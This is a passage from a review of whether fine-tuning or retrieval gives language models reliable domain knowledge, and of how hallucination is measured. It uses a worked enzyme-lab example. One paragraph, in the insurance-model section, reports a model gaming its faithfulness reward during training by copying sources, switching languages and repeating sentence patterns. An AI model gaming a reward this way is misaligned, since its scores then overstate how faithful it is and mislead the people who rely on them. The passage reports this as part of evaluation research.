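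Here K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of all training examples. If half the examples are unknown, learning only the known half gives 40.6%, and learning all of them gives 36.4%.

The damage was clearest when all the training facts were unknown. After the best number of passes through the data, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions on which it had originally been most reliable, but that fell to 55.8% after 50 passes. The score uses wrong answers as a proxy for hallucination, so it doesn't separate confident inventions from other mistakes.

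Stopping the training early prevented nearly all the harm, but by then the model had learned only a small part of the unknown facts. A laboratory that trains a model mainly to add new facts therefore has to choose between stopping before the model has learned most of them and continuing at the risk of errors on subjects the model used to know.

### Later tests of the early results

Several later studies found related effects. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes one in which models became more likely to give a newly learned answer even in irrelevant contexts. A model trained on the calcium finding might then mention calcium when asked about a different enzyme. In another study it describes, fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers they had learned for unfamiliar training questions. Training a model on unfamiliar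 questions with the answer "not stated" might therefore teach it to abstain.

Nie and colleagues tested again whether training teaches models new facts, this time with models from 2024. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 30.2% of 162 questions about recent events. It answered 29.6% correctly after continued pretraining, 34.0% after fine-tuning and 35.8% after both. These scores differ from the first by one to nine questions, which agrees with the earlier finding that ordinary training adds few facts.

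A different training method raised the score to 54.9%. For each training question, the model chooses one answer with relevant passages in its prompt and another without them. Training then raises the probability of the passages and of the answer chosen with them, and lowers the probability of the answer chosen without them. When the two answers are the same, only the passages affect the weights. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. The method took eight processor hours instead of one.

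Training and test questions came from the same short text, so training may have covered some of the tested facts. This overlap can't explain the whole gain, because ordinary fine-tuning used the same training questions and improved by only four points. But the main comparison doesn't include retrieval, so it can't show whether the new method removes the advantage that Ovadia and colleagues found for retrieval.

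Training also made the models worse at explaining their correct answers. GPT-4 Turbo judged these explanations on medical exam questions. Before training, 5% of them failed. This rose to at least 13% after continued pretraining or fine-tuning, and to 7% with the new method. A laboratory that wants a model to interpret variants as well as name them should test it on both tasks.

### Two studies of scientific knowledge

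In *Generation-Augmented Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on one base model, Qwen3-8B, using questions about catalysts and vaccine adjuvants (substances that strengthen the immune response). They also proposed their own method, which trains a small expert model on the field and passes a compressed form of that model's internal activity to the unchanged base model.

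| Method | Catalysts, judge's score (0–10) | Adjuvants, judge's score (0–10) | Adjuvants, similarity in meaning (0–100) | General questions (% exactly right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 6.08 | 5.61 | 75.0 | 42.2 |
| Retrieval | 6.75 | 6.04 | 81.8 | – |
| Retrieval with a knowledge graph | 6.92 | 6.12 | 79.3 | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 7.92 | 6.72 | 80.2 | 37.7 |
| The proposed method | 8.40 | 7.19 | 82.4 | 42.4 |

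The model judge scored LoRA above retrieval in both fields, which appears to reverse the 2023 result. However, LoRA had trained on 3,661 question–answer pairs about catalysts and 21,614 about adjuvants, from the same sources as the test questions, while retrieval had only the papers. The trained model could therefore learn how long reference answers usually are and which points they cover. This matters because every score in the two fields rewarded similarity to the reference answer, and none counted hallucinations. On adjuvants, plain retrieval scored higher than LoRA for similarity of meaning.

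Fine-tuning also lowered the score for general questions by 4.4 points. The proposed method avoided this drop because it left the base model's weights unchanged and used a separate step to send general questions directly to that model.

The proposed method's mistakes included confusing nanometres with micrometres when giving a particle size, an error that would matter to a laboratory. Retrieval copied the exact figure from the paper but made other mistakes, such as using passages about the adjuvant AbISCO-100 to answer a question about AbISCO-300.

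Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation*, planned a three-stage programme for combustion science: plain retrieval, retrieval with a knowledge graph, and continued pretraining on a collection of 3.5 billion tokens. They have tested only the first stage. On 436 questions, accuracy depended heavily on the supplied text:

| Text in the prompt | Correct answers |
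|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Combustion texts without the answer | 21% |
| Five passages found by search | 58% |
| The source sentences for the question | 87% |

The search found the right passage for only 44% of the questions. Even when it did, accuracy was about 70%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the distracting passages around it. They conclude that a reliable model for the field needs knowledge graphs and continued pretraining. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows only that plain retrieval falls short. The best result came from putting the right sentences in the prompt, which is the purpose of a curated knowledge base.

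The gap between 23% and 87% comes partly from how the questions were selected. The test included only questions that GPT-5 failed without the source and passed with it. Ordinary questions would probably show a smaller benefit from the source.

### Lower hallucination in an insurance model

Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese financial company Ant Group report the strongest case for domain training. Their INS-S1-32B model is a version of Qwen3-32B trained for insurance. The training raised its score on an insurance test from 78.7 to 87.4 and cut its hallucination rate from 2.8% to 0.6%.

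The hallucination rate comes from a program that checks whether a source text supports a summary, so it covers only faithfulness errors. A summary that repeated the mistyped 20 mM would pass. The same measure served as a reward during training. At first the model raised its reward by copying the source word for word. When the team penalised copying, the model mixed Chinese and English to avoid the penalty, and after a further correction it began repeating sentence patterns. The team penalised each of these behaviours, but the measure is still a weak test of the finished model, because a model usually scores better on a measure it was trained against than on a new one.

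The claim that general ability didn't suffer is roughly right. The general average fell from 79.25 to 78.70 in one comparison and rose from 79.22 to 80.08 in another. The team had mixed in about 110,000 general examples with answers from the original model, to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. LoRA training on domain questions alone, without this protection, led to a much larger loss of 4.4 points in the study by Li and colleagues.

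Smaller experiments in the same project suggest that the training taught models how to check claims more than it taught them textbook knowledge. Examples meant to add textbook knowledge raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on insurance theory from 77.8 to 80.9. Examples that demonstrated how to check a claim against a policy raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on liability questions from 62.7 to 92.3. The models and tests differ, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the second is much larger.

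### The clinical evidence

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 clinical studies, of which seven covered fine-tuning, 17 retrieval and 11 systems that combined the two. It recommends fine-tuning for narrow classification, retrieval for questions about guidelines, and combined systems for complex tasks.

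Their examples make this plausible. Fine-tuning on only 350 patient visits brought GPT-3 to 87.3% on children's diagnoses, close to the paediatricians' 91.3%. Access to a single cardiology guideline raised GPT-4o from 71.1% to 92.1% on questions about that guideline. But the tasks and models differ, so these results can't show that fine-tuning would have done worse on the guideline questions or retrieval worse on the diagnoses.

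Supplied text probably helps any model that lacks the particular facts, including reasoning models. DeepSeek R1 rose from 78.9% to 94.7% with the cardiology guideline, although the review cites a study that included this model to suggest that reasoning models gain little from retrieval. Patel and colleagues also found that narrow, well-curated collections worked better than broad ones for guideline questions, which is encouraging for a set of ten summaries.

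Of the 35 studies, 25 were judged to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. Few studies reported hallucination rates. Simple changes to the prompt often moved accuracy by 5 to 15 points, enough to reverse many comparisons between methods if the prompts differ. Results could also fail to carry over to other hospitals. A stroke system that combined fine-tuning with structured prompts got 99.0% of cases right at its own hospital and 79.1% at another.

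The laboratory would learn more from a comparison that used one base model, the same papers for each method, equal tuning effort, and questions written by someone who had not seen the training examples. Ovadia and colleagues came closest to this, but they used retrieval instead of a complete knowledge base in the prompt, and they tested models from 2023.

### Training a model to use supplied text

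The methods can also work together. Rakin, Shibly and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation Models for Question Answering*, trained both the search and the answering model of an older retrieval system on hotel conversations. People rated answers to 100 questions without knowing which version of the system had written them. Ninety questions were about passages the team had altered to include false or contradictory information, and ten had no answer in the collection.

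| Rating of the answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or irrelevant | 29 | 15 |
| Supported and correct | 40 | 18 |
| Supported but ambiguous | 15 | 37 |
| Supported but incomplete | 5 | 24 |
| Supported with other faults | 11 | 6 |

Training cut the unsupported answers from 29 to 15, but it also more than halved the fully correct ones. The system seems to have become safer partly by giving vaguer answers, so the drop overstates the improvement. The paper also reports hallucinated responses to all ten questions without an answer, so training on hotel conversations had not taught the models to abstain.

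Zhu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model directly in that skill, using examples that required it to refuse when evidence was missing, pick the relevant passage from among distractors, summarise a source and check claims against evidence. These examples raised its factuality score from 74.8 to 81.3, and adding examples of insurance questions with retrieved text raised it to 88.4. Ovadia and colleagues instead trained their models on the articles themselves, and the models then used retrieved passages less well. The two projects differ in many other ways, but they suggest that combining training with retrieved text works better when the training examples show the model how to use a source.

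### Does training teach form while context supplies facts?

A common rule is that training changes how a model answers, while text in the prompt supplies the facts. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes a related view, that models acquire facts mainly in pretraining and fine-tuning mostly teaches them to apply what they already know. Models learn unknown facts slowly, which supports this view. So does the difference between the 3-point gain in insurance theory and the 30-point gain on liability questions.

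The rule is wrong, though, about what training can do. Pretraining is a form of training, and it gave the model all its original facts. Training on paraphrases raised Mistral 7B's score on new events by 11 points, and the method of Nie and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25. The difficulty comes from having too few examples of each fact and from how ordinary training uses them. A company with millions of documents may overcome this, but a laboratory with ten papers probably won't.

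The other half of the rule has exceptions too. The expert guides in SkillsBench improved results largely by explaining procedures, so context can also teach form. *FineTuneBench* (2024), which tests commercial fine-tuning services, notes that models do not reliably follow supplied text that conflicts with their training. GPT-5.2 still had this problem in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

For the laboratory, the rule is still a sensible starting point. The summaries should stay in the prompt, where staff can correct and cite them. If the model keeps misreading tables or inventing pH values, fine-tuning might help. The training examples could use invented enzymes with different measurements each time, and some should have "not stated" as the right answer. The model would then have to read the table instead of relying on memorised facts.

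## Studies of how hallucination is measured

The studies above counted errors in very different ways, and the method can change the result. In the study of oral cancer guidelines, for example, a model judge flagged far more answers than the human reviewers did.

To compare the methods, suppose the laboratory's knowledge base also contains summary 9, an older finding that no variant of the enzyme keeps more than half of its activity at 60 °C. The new measurements overturn it, because V2 keeps 76%. The staff ask which variant keeps the largest share, and different runs produce these outputs:

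| Output | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | "V4 keeps the largest share, with 74 units at 60 °C. It has the added bond, and variants with this bond kept more of their activity in an earlier study." | Wrong, because the 74 units belong to V2 |
| Contradiction | "V2 keeps 76% of its activity, so the limit of one half in summary 9 no longer holds." | Right |
| Addition | "V2 keeps the largest share. It has the added disulfide bond, which joins two cysteines." | Right, but the fact about cysteines is in neither the summaries nor the table |

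### Word overlap and similarity in meaning

ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, compares an output with a reference text. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is

2L / (m + n)

If the reference answer is "V2 keeps the largest share of its activity", the wrong answer "V4 keeps the largest share of its activity" matches seven of the eight words and scores 0.88. The right answer "The most heat-resistant variant is V2" scores only 0.14, because the two words it shares with the reference, "the" and "V2", appear in the opposite order. Researchers often count any score below 0.3 as a hallucination, which would mean rejecting the right answer here and accepting the wrong one.

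*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L and a model judge with human verdicts on 200 short answers from a small, older Mistral model:

| Method | Share of flagged answers that were wrong | Share of wrong answers flagged | Agreement with people (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40% | 96% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 74% | 96% | 0.72 |

The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on ordinary answers. ROUGE-L also penalises length, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were true.

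This affects research on hallucination detectors, which try to predict which answers are wrong. Researchers usually score a detector by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how little probability a model assigned to its own words. On one question set it scored 0.85 when ROUGE-L was used to label answers as right or wrong, but 0.58 when the judge was used. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. The problem was much smaller for a Llama model, where three of the six detectors scored slightly or clearly higher under the judge. With the Mistral model, measuring the average length of ten answers scored 0.71, almost as high as the best detector (0.73).

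Other measures turn each text into a vector and compare the vectors, as a retrieval system does. They recognise paraphrases better but are just as poor at detecting wrong details, such as 20 mM calcium instead of 2 mM.

Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, used both kinds of measure in a field close to the laboratory's. They had six models summarise eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology and used each summary's similarity to its abstract as an indirect measure of hallucination. Repeating one or two key sentences in the prompt raised the word overlap, but so did repeating randomly chosen sentences. Jaaouine and King conclude that prompt design could affect hallucination, but the models may just have copied more of the repeated wording, which raises the overlap even if the rest of the summary is false. The misreading would also get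 a higher overlap score, since half of it paraphrases summary 3.

### Checking numbers and claims against the source

A program can check numbers without a reference answer. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested such a program on explanations of credit card recommendations. For every claim, the model had to list the evidence, names and numbers it used. The program checked that each item existed in the supplied data and that the evidence was of the right type for the claim. It rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

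Gupta stresses that these are not hallucination rates. After one round of corrections, at least 97% of each model's remaining failures involved the wrong type of evidence, which doesn't make a claim false. The program also required an exact match, so it rejected 2400.0 where the data had 2400.00. It could also miss errors, because it didn't check numbers in the text that the model left out of its list.

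This kind of check, like the number filter in the bedside system, would accept the misreading but reject the contradiction, because the calculated 76% is not in the table.

Splitting an answer into claims allows a closer check. *GSAR* (2026) describes how RAGAS, a widely used set of measures, does this:

1. A model splits the answer into short, separate claims.
2. A model judge decides for each claim whether the supplied text supports it.
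3. The faithfulness score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

The table contradicts two of the misreading's four claims, that V4 keeps the largest share and that it has 74 units. The other two, about V4's bond and the earlier study, are correct, so the misreading scores 50%. The addition scores 67%, because the supplied text supports two of its three claims. But if the misreading also repeated eight correct statements from the summaries, its score would rise to 10 out of 12, or 83%. It would then look more faithful than the addition while still naming the wrong variant. *GSAR* makes a related criticism, that existing scores give the same weight to a claim backed by a verified value and one backed by general domain knowledge.

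How the contradiction is scored depends on whether the judge gives priority to the table or to summary 9. Even without a conflict, judges can have trouble recognising a valid conclusion drawn from several passages. In *MuninAI* (2026), which tests a research assistant, the claims that the judge did not mark as supported were typically drawn from a combination of passages, not invented.

A high faithfulness score also doesn't mean that an answer is useful. The answer "The table lists four variants" is entirely faithful but doesn't answer the question. In *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, faithfulness ranged from 0.20 to 0.83, and only five of the ten most faithful models were among the ten best at answering questions. Gupta found that GPT-4o mini's claims passed more often when it had only an outline of the data (26.1%) than when it had all the evidence (19.7%), but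 with only the outline it produced fewer valid claims per explanation (1.29 instead of 1.60). Studies that report a rate should therefore also report how many valid claims the outputs contained.

### True additions and outside evidence

A check against the supplied text counts the cysteine sentence as an error, although the sentence is true. The check therefore works for enforcing the laboratory's instruction to use only that text, but not for testing whether the output is true.

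*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries by people with summaries by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When four claim-splitting methods were used to check the summaries against outside sources, the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. When the summaries were checked against only the source document, the human ones scored below the models' average on one of the five datasets, where the task invited writers to explain technical terms. Many of the writers' explanations were true but absent from the source.

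Outside sources can confirm that a disulfide bond joins two cysteines, but not that V2 has 74 units of activity at 60 °C, because nobody has published that measurement yet. The laboratory needs to check measurements against its own table, statements about earlier studies against the papers, and background facts against outside sources.

Current tests of document-based answers only partly measure how well curated summaries keep models accurate. *MARCH* (2026) uses several of these tests, including RAGTruth, FaithBench and FACTS Grounding, which together cover question answering, summaries and texts written from data. FACTS Grounding tests whether a single document supports the whole response. A high score on it doesn't show what a model does when a new table contradicts an old summary.

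### Model judges

The errors a model judge can detect depend on the material it receives. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 as a judge in several ways. In one version, the judge received only the question and the answer, and looked for signs such as suspiciously specific details. Such a judge would have no reason to reject the misreading. In other versions, it also had the expected answer. For summaries of financial texts, it had the source, a list of key facts and definitions of ten error types. These included assigning a fact to the wrong entity, which is the mistake about V4, and broadening a narrow claim, which models often do when they summarise papers.

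In Gupta's study, GPT-4o compared pairs of explanations without the underlying data and chose the one in first position in 83% of cases. It also preferred explanations by models that were given only the outline of the data. Showing each pair in both orders reduces the effect of position, but the judge would still need the data to recognise a wrong number. Judges may also favour text by their own model, so Liu and colleagues ignored each model's verdicts on its own summaries.

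How well judges agree with people varies greatly between tasks:

- Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, had GPT-4o label single sentences about facts from Wikipedia. It matched 97.8% of 274 human labels.
- In *SimXAI* (2026), a judge agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether answers were faithful to the output of a software tool. On whether a question about heart-rate prediction depended on earlier conversation, agreement fell to 76.6%.
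- *CQA-Eval* (2025) cites a study in which experts agreed with GPT-4o on the correctness of clinical answers 75% of the time, and another that found much lower agreement in dietetics and mental health.
- In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether passages from a case explained a court's decision. Most reached only what researchers call fair agreement with a legal expert, and they often contradicted each other about the same document. With 30 documents, even these estimates are unreliable.

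*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of language models used as judges. In the studies that compared their judges with people, agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. Only six of the 134 gave the judge retrieved evidence, such as clinical guidelines, to check answers against.

Even high agreement can mean little when errors are rare. If 5% of the laboratory's outputs are wrong, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time. The laboratory would learn more by measuring the share of known errors the judge catches and the share of correct outputs it rejects. The misreading and its variations would make good test cases.

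### Human experts

Experts disagree too, especially on questions of degree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two legal annotators rated a model's analyses of court judgments from 1 to 5. They gave identical ratings in 64.3% of cases for how generally the model stated a legal issue, and in 100% for how well it reported the outcome. On every scale, their ratings differed by at most one point in at least 89% of cases.

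Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two experts check 100 outputs and each flags five, but they have only two in common. They agree on 94 outputs, yet kappa is only 0.37, because two people who each flag 5% at random would agree on 90.5%. The experts agree that most outputs are good, but they disagree on six of the eight that at least one of them flagged. *From Judgments to Issues* warns that kappa is unstable when nearly all ratings are the same, so a laboratory with few errors should report the counts as well. For comparison, the three annotators in *The Illusion of Progress*, who only had to decide whether short answers were correct, reached a kappa of 0.80.

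Unclear instructions cause some of the disagreement. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis that found recurring flaws, such as an ambiguous definition or a missing rule for difficult cases, in 77% of the guidelines that language researchers gave to human evaluators. All three of the laboratory's outputs could be difficult cases. An expert who looks for disagreement with the summaries would mark the contradiction as an error, while one who looks for false statements would approve it. The staff should write down how to score each type before anyone starts.

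Studies that use human ratings should ask about accuracy separately from style. In the ratings that Liu and colleagues collected, raters found the summaries by GPT and Claude more coherent than the human-written ones, but less faithful and less informative. A single question about overall quality would not have shown this difference.

### Questions without an answer

Roig measured fabrication with unanswerable questions, which can be scored without judging wording or importance because the right response is "not stated" and any specific answer is an error. Such questions work best when the model can't know the answer from training. Ridder and Schilling ensured this by using facts that had appeared on Wikipedia only after the models were trained. They asked each question with two prompts, one containing the relevant passage and the other an unrelated one. Across both, about 21% of Llama 2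 7B's sentences were hallucinations, but the rate ranged from about 16% with one prompt template to between 32% and 40% with another. The model and templates are old, but the spread is a reason to keep the wording of instructions constant in any comparison.

Researchers can easily label a question "unanswerable" when it has an answer. Pawar and colleagues gave models long documents with sets of five questions, the last of which was supposed to have no answer in the document. One of these last questions asked what special provisions the European Union's AI Act makes for AI in financial services. The Act does contain rules for financial institutions, so a correct answer would have counted as a fabrication. A second person could catch such errors by searching the laboratory's summaries and table for an answer to each question labelled unanswerable.

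This measure gives no information about the three outputs, because their question has an answer. A model could abstain perfectly and still confuse V2 with V4.

### Agreement across repeated samples

When there is nothing to check an answer against, one can ask the same question several times. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Software collects N answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the share p of answers in each group. The entropy is

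−Σ p · log p

Semantic entropy is zero if a model's repeated answers to a question all have the same meaning, and higher if they are spread over several meanings. The idea is that a model that makes something up will make up something different each time.

Low temperature undermines this idea. In the earlier example without summaries, the model preferred the wrong answer, magnesium, to calcium and zinc:

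| Temperature | Chance that a single answer is wrong | Chance that ten answers all say "magnesium" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 93% | 43% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 94% | 0.04 |

As the temperature falls, the answers get worse even though the entropy improves. If the summaries make calcium the most likely answer, the entropy at a temperature of 0.1 is 0.01. Ten samples are too few to distinguish that from 0.04, so the measure gives the same result for a right answer and a wrong one.

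Agreement on wrong answers is also common at a temperature of 1. Pawar and colleagues collected ten answers to each question at this setting and used software to group them by the similarity of their vectors. Among questions the model got wrong, the share with all ten answers in one group ranged from 39% for ambiguous questions to 99% for summaries of financial texts. Some of these answers may have differed in important details, because this method can put "December 15, 2022" and "December 15, 2021" in the same group.

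Raising the temperature did not reliably improve detection. Pawar and colleagues built a detector that combines the differences between answers with the probabilities of their tokens. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 increased its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.71 on questions that combine several documents, but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.46 on ambiguous ones. The token probabilities added some information, but between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers with full agreement, depending on the dataset, still looked more certain than a typical right answer.

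If the laboratory's model misreads the table the same way every time, the misreading gets a perfect score.

### Separating the numbers from added assumptions

Written explanations of a prediction model's output resemble the laboratory's interpretations because both combine figures from a table with general knowledge. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) develops measures that score these two parts separately.

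In one of their examples, a small prediction model estimates whether a football team will have the man of the match. A table shows how much each factor, such as goals or shots, raised or lowered the estimate. A language model turns the table into a short text. A second language model then reads the text and extracts four things for each factor:

- its rank, meaning how important the text makes it compared with the others
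- its sign, meaning whether it raised or lowered the estimate
- its value, if the text gives one
- any assumption the text adds, such as "Scoring goals is a key factor"

A program compares the ranks, signs and values with the table. The assumptions get a separate score, because the table can't confirm or refute them.

With GPT-4o doing the extraction, the program flagged all 60 texts written from tables with scrambled values and passed 52 of 53 correct texts written by people. Similarity to a human text was far less useful for detecting errors. When the researchers inverted the ranks and signs in the table before giving it to the model, nearly all the ranks and most of the signs in the resulting texts didn't match the original table. Yet their cosine similarity to the human texts fell by only about 0.01 or less, from around 0.93.

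In that test, the four models also gave 15% to 31% of the signs as they were in the original table. A model that simply followed the inverted table would have done so for about 4%. The models seem to have replaced implausible findings, such as goals lowering a team's chances, with plausible ones. All four date from 2024 and newer models may do this less, but a laboratory with unexpected measurements should test for it.

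The assumptions were harder to score. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried using perplexity, which should be higher for unreasonable statements because they are less probable. Perplexity rose for 42 of 47 assumptions that they deliberately made unreasonable. But in texts written from inverted tables, it fell for two of the four models, possibly because the models had generated plausible-sounding reasons for false claims.

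The laboratory could extract the top-ranked variant, the direction of the bond's effect, each value with its variant, and each added assumption. This would catch the misreading, because V4's value in the table is 64. The number filter missed it because it did not match values to names. The check would find no errors in the addition, but would leave one assumption for an expert to check. The method is only a partial answer because it relies on the table being correct and can't establish whether an explanation is true.

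### The three outputs compared

| Measure | Misreading | Contradiction | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the summaries | Fairly high | Low | Low |
| Search for each number in the table | Passes | Fails on 76% | Passes |
| Claims checked against summaries and table | 2 of 4 supported | 2 or 3 of 3, depending on which source has priority | 2 of 3 supported |
| The same, plus outside sources | 2 of 4 | 2 or 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
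| Model judge without the table | Probably passes | May fail for contradicting summary 9 | Passes |
| Model judge with the right answer | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Question without an answer | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Agreement across runs | Passes if the model repeats it | Passes if the model repeats it | Passes if the model repeats it |
| Values and ranks matched to variants | Fails | Passes | Passes, with one assumption to check |
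| Expert with the table and the papers | Fails | Passes | Passes if the rules allow additions |

Several of these measures score the only wrong output at least as high as a correct one. Every measure that rejects it compares it with the table or with an answer derived from the table.

### Why new data have no answer key

The laboratory can calculate that V2 keeps the largest share, but it can't look up the reason as it could with a benchmark, whose answers are already known. It made its measurements to learn something nobody knew. Its experts can check whether the summaries support an explanation and whether the table fits it, but they can't confirm that the explanation is true.

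Three methods can partly substitute for a complete answer key. Ordinary software can answer every question that needs only arithmetic or a lookup. For questions of interpretation, researchers can alter the data tables so that they know which conclusion should change. A new experiment can test an explanation directly. For example, if the added bond protects V2, removing it should reduce the share of activity that V2 keeps at 60 °C.

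To compare answers with and without the knowledge base, the laboratory should check both sets against the same table and papers. *MuninAI* could not calculate a faithfulness score for its version without documents, because that version had no supplied text to check against. That version still answered 34% to 41% of the questions correctly.

### A minimal test

A small test can combine the checks suggested so far. It needs about fifty questions, some of them unanswerable, and four versions of the prompt:

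| Version | Summaries | Table | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge base | None | Original | What the model can do without help |
| Knowledge base | All ten | Original | How much the summaries help |
| Corrupted knowledge base | One contains a planted false finding | Original | How often a curator's mistake reaches the output |
| Altered data | All ten | Values swapped between variants | Whether the model reads the table or repeats what the literature suggests |

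The instructions and the model version should stay the same throughout. If the model accepts a temperature setting, the staff can run every version at 0.1 and at 1, which gives 400 outputs. Running ten of the questions five times in each condition shows how much the answers vary.

Two experts who did not write the summaries should score the outputs independently, in random order and without knowing which version produced each one. Someone should first remove phrases that reveal the version, such as "according to summary 3". For each output, the experts record whether the main answer is right, whether every value belongs to the right variant, whether the original papers support the statements about earlier work, and whether any additions are true. A third person settles disagreements. A model can replace the experts later if it catches nearly all the errors they found.

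### How many outputs to check

Fifty questions are enough to reveal a large effect. With 50 outputs per version, a test has an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 5% from one of about 24%. Smaller differences need many more. The usual formula for the number of outputs per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For rates of 5% and 10%, this is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or 432 outputs per version. The staff would expect to find about 22 errors in one set and 43 in the other.

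The number changes with the design:

| Comparison of 5% with 10% | Outputs to check |
|---|---|
| Two versions, different questions | 432 per version |
| Two versions, same questions | About 280 per version |
| One version against a fixed limit of 10% | About 240 |
| Two versions, different questions, scored by an imperfect judge | About 1,300 per version |

Using the same questions for both versions helps because some questions are hard for both. The figure of 280 assumes that 3% of questions fail in both versions, 7% only in the worse one and 2% only in the better one. The imperfect judge in the last row catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. It would report error rates of 14% and 18% instead of the true 5% and 10%, a smaller difference that is harder to detect. A seemingly accurate judge can therefore triple the amount of checking needed, though its time costs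 much less than an expert's.

Repeated runs can't replace new questions. If the correlation between errors on the same question is 0.8, five runs of 100 questions give 500 outputs but only as much information as about 119 independent ones. At a temperature of 0.1, the correlation is probably higher. Errors in claims from the same output are also correlated, so Gupta estimated the uncertainty by drawing whole cases at random, with all their claims. The laboratory could do the same with whole questions.

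Few laboratories have hundreds of real questions about one table. A program can generate more by filling tables with invented measurements and calculating the right answers. Those questions could be used to measure how often the model misreads a table. Experts would still have to judge the model's explanations, but they could concentrate on the real data.
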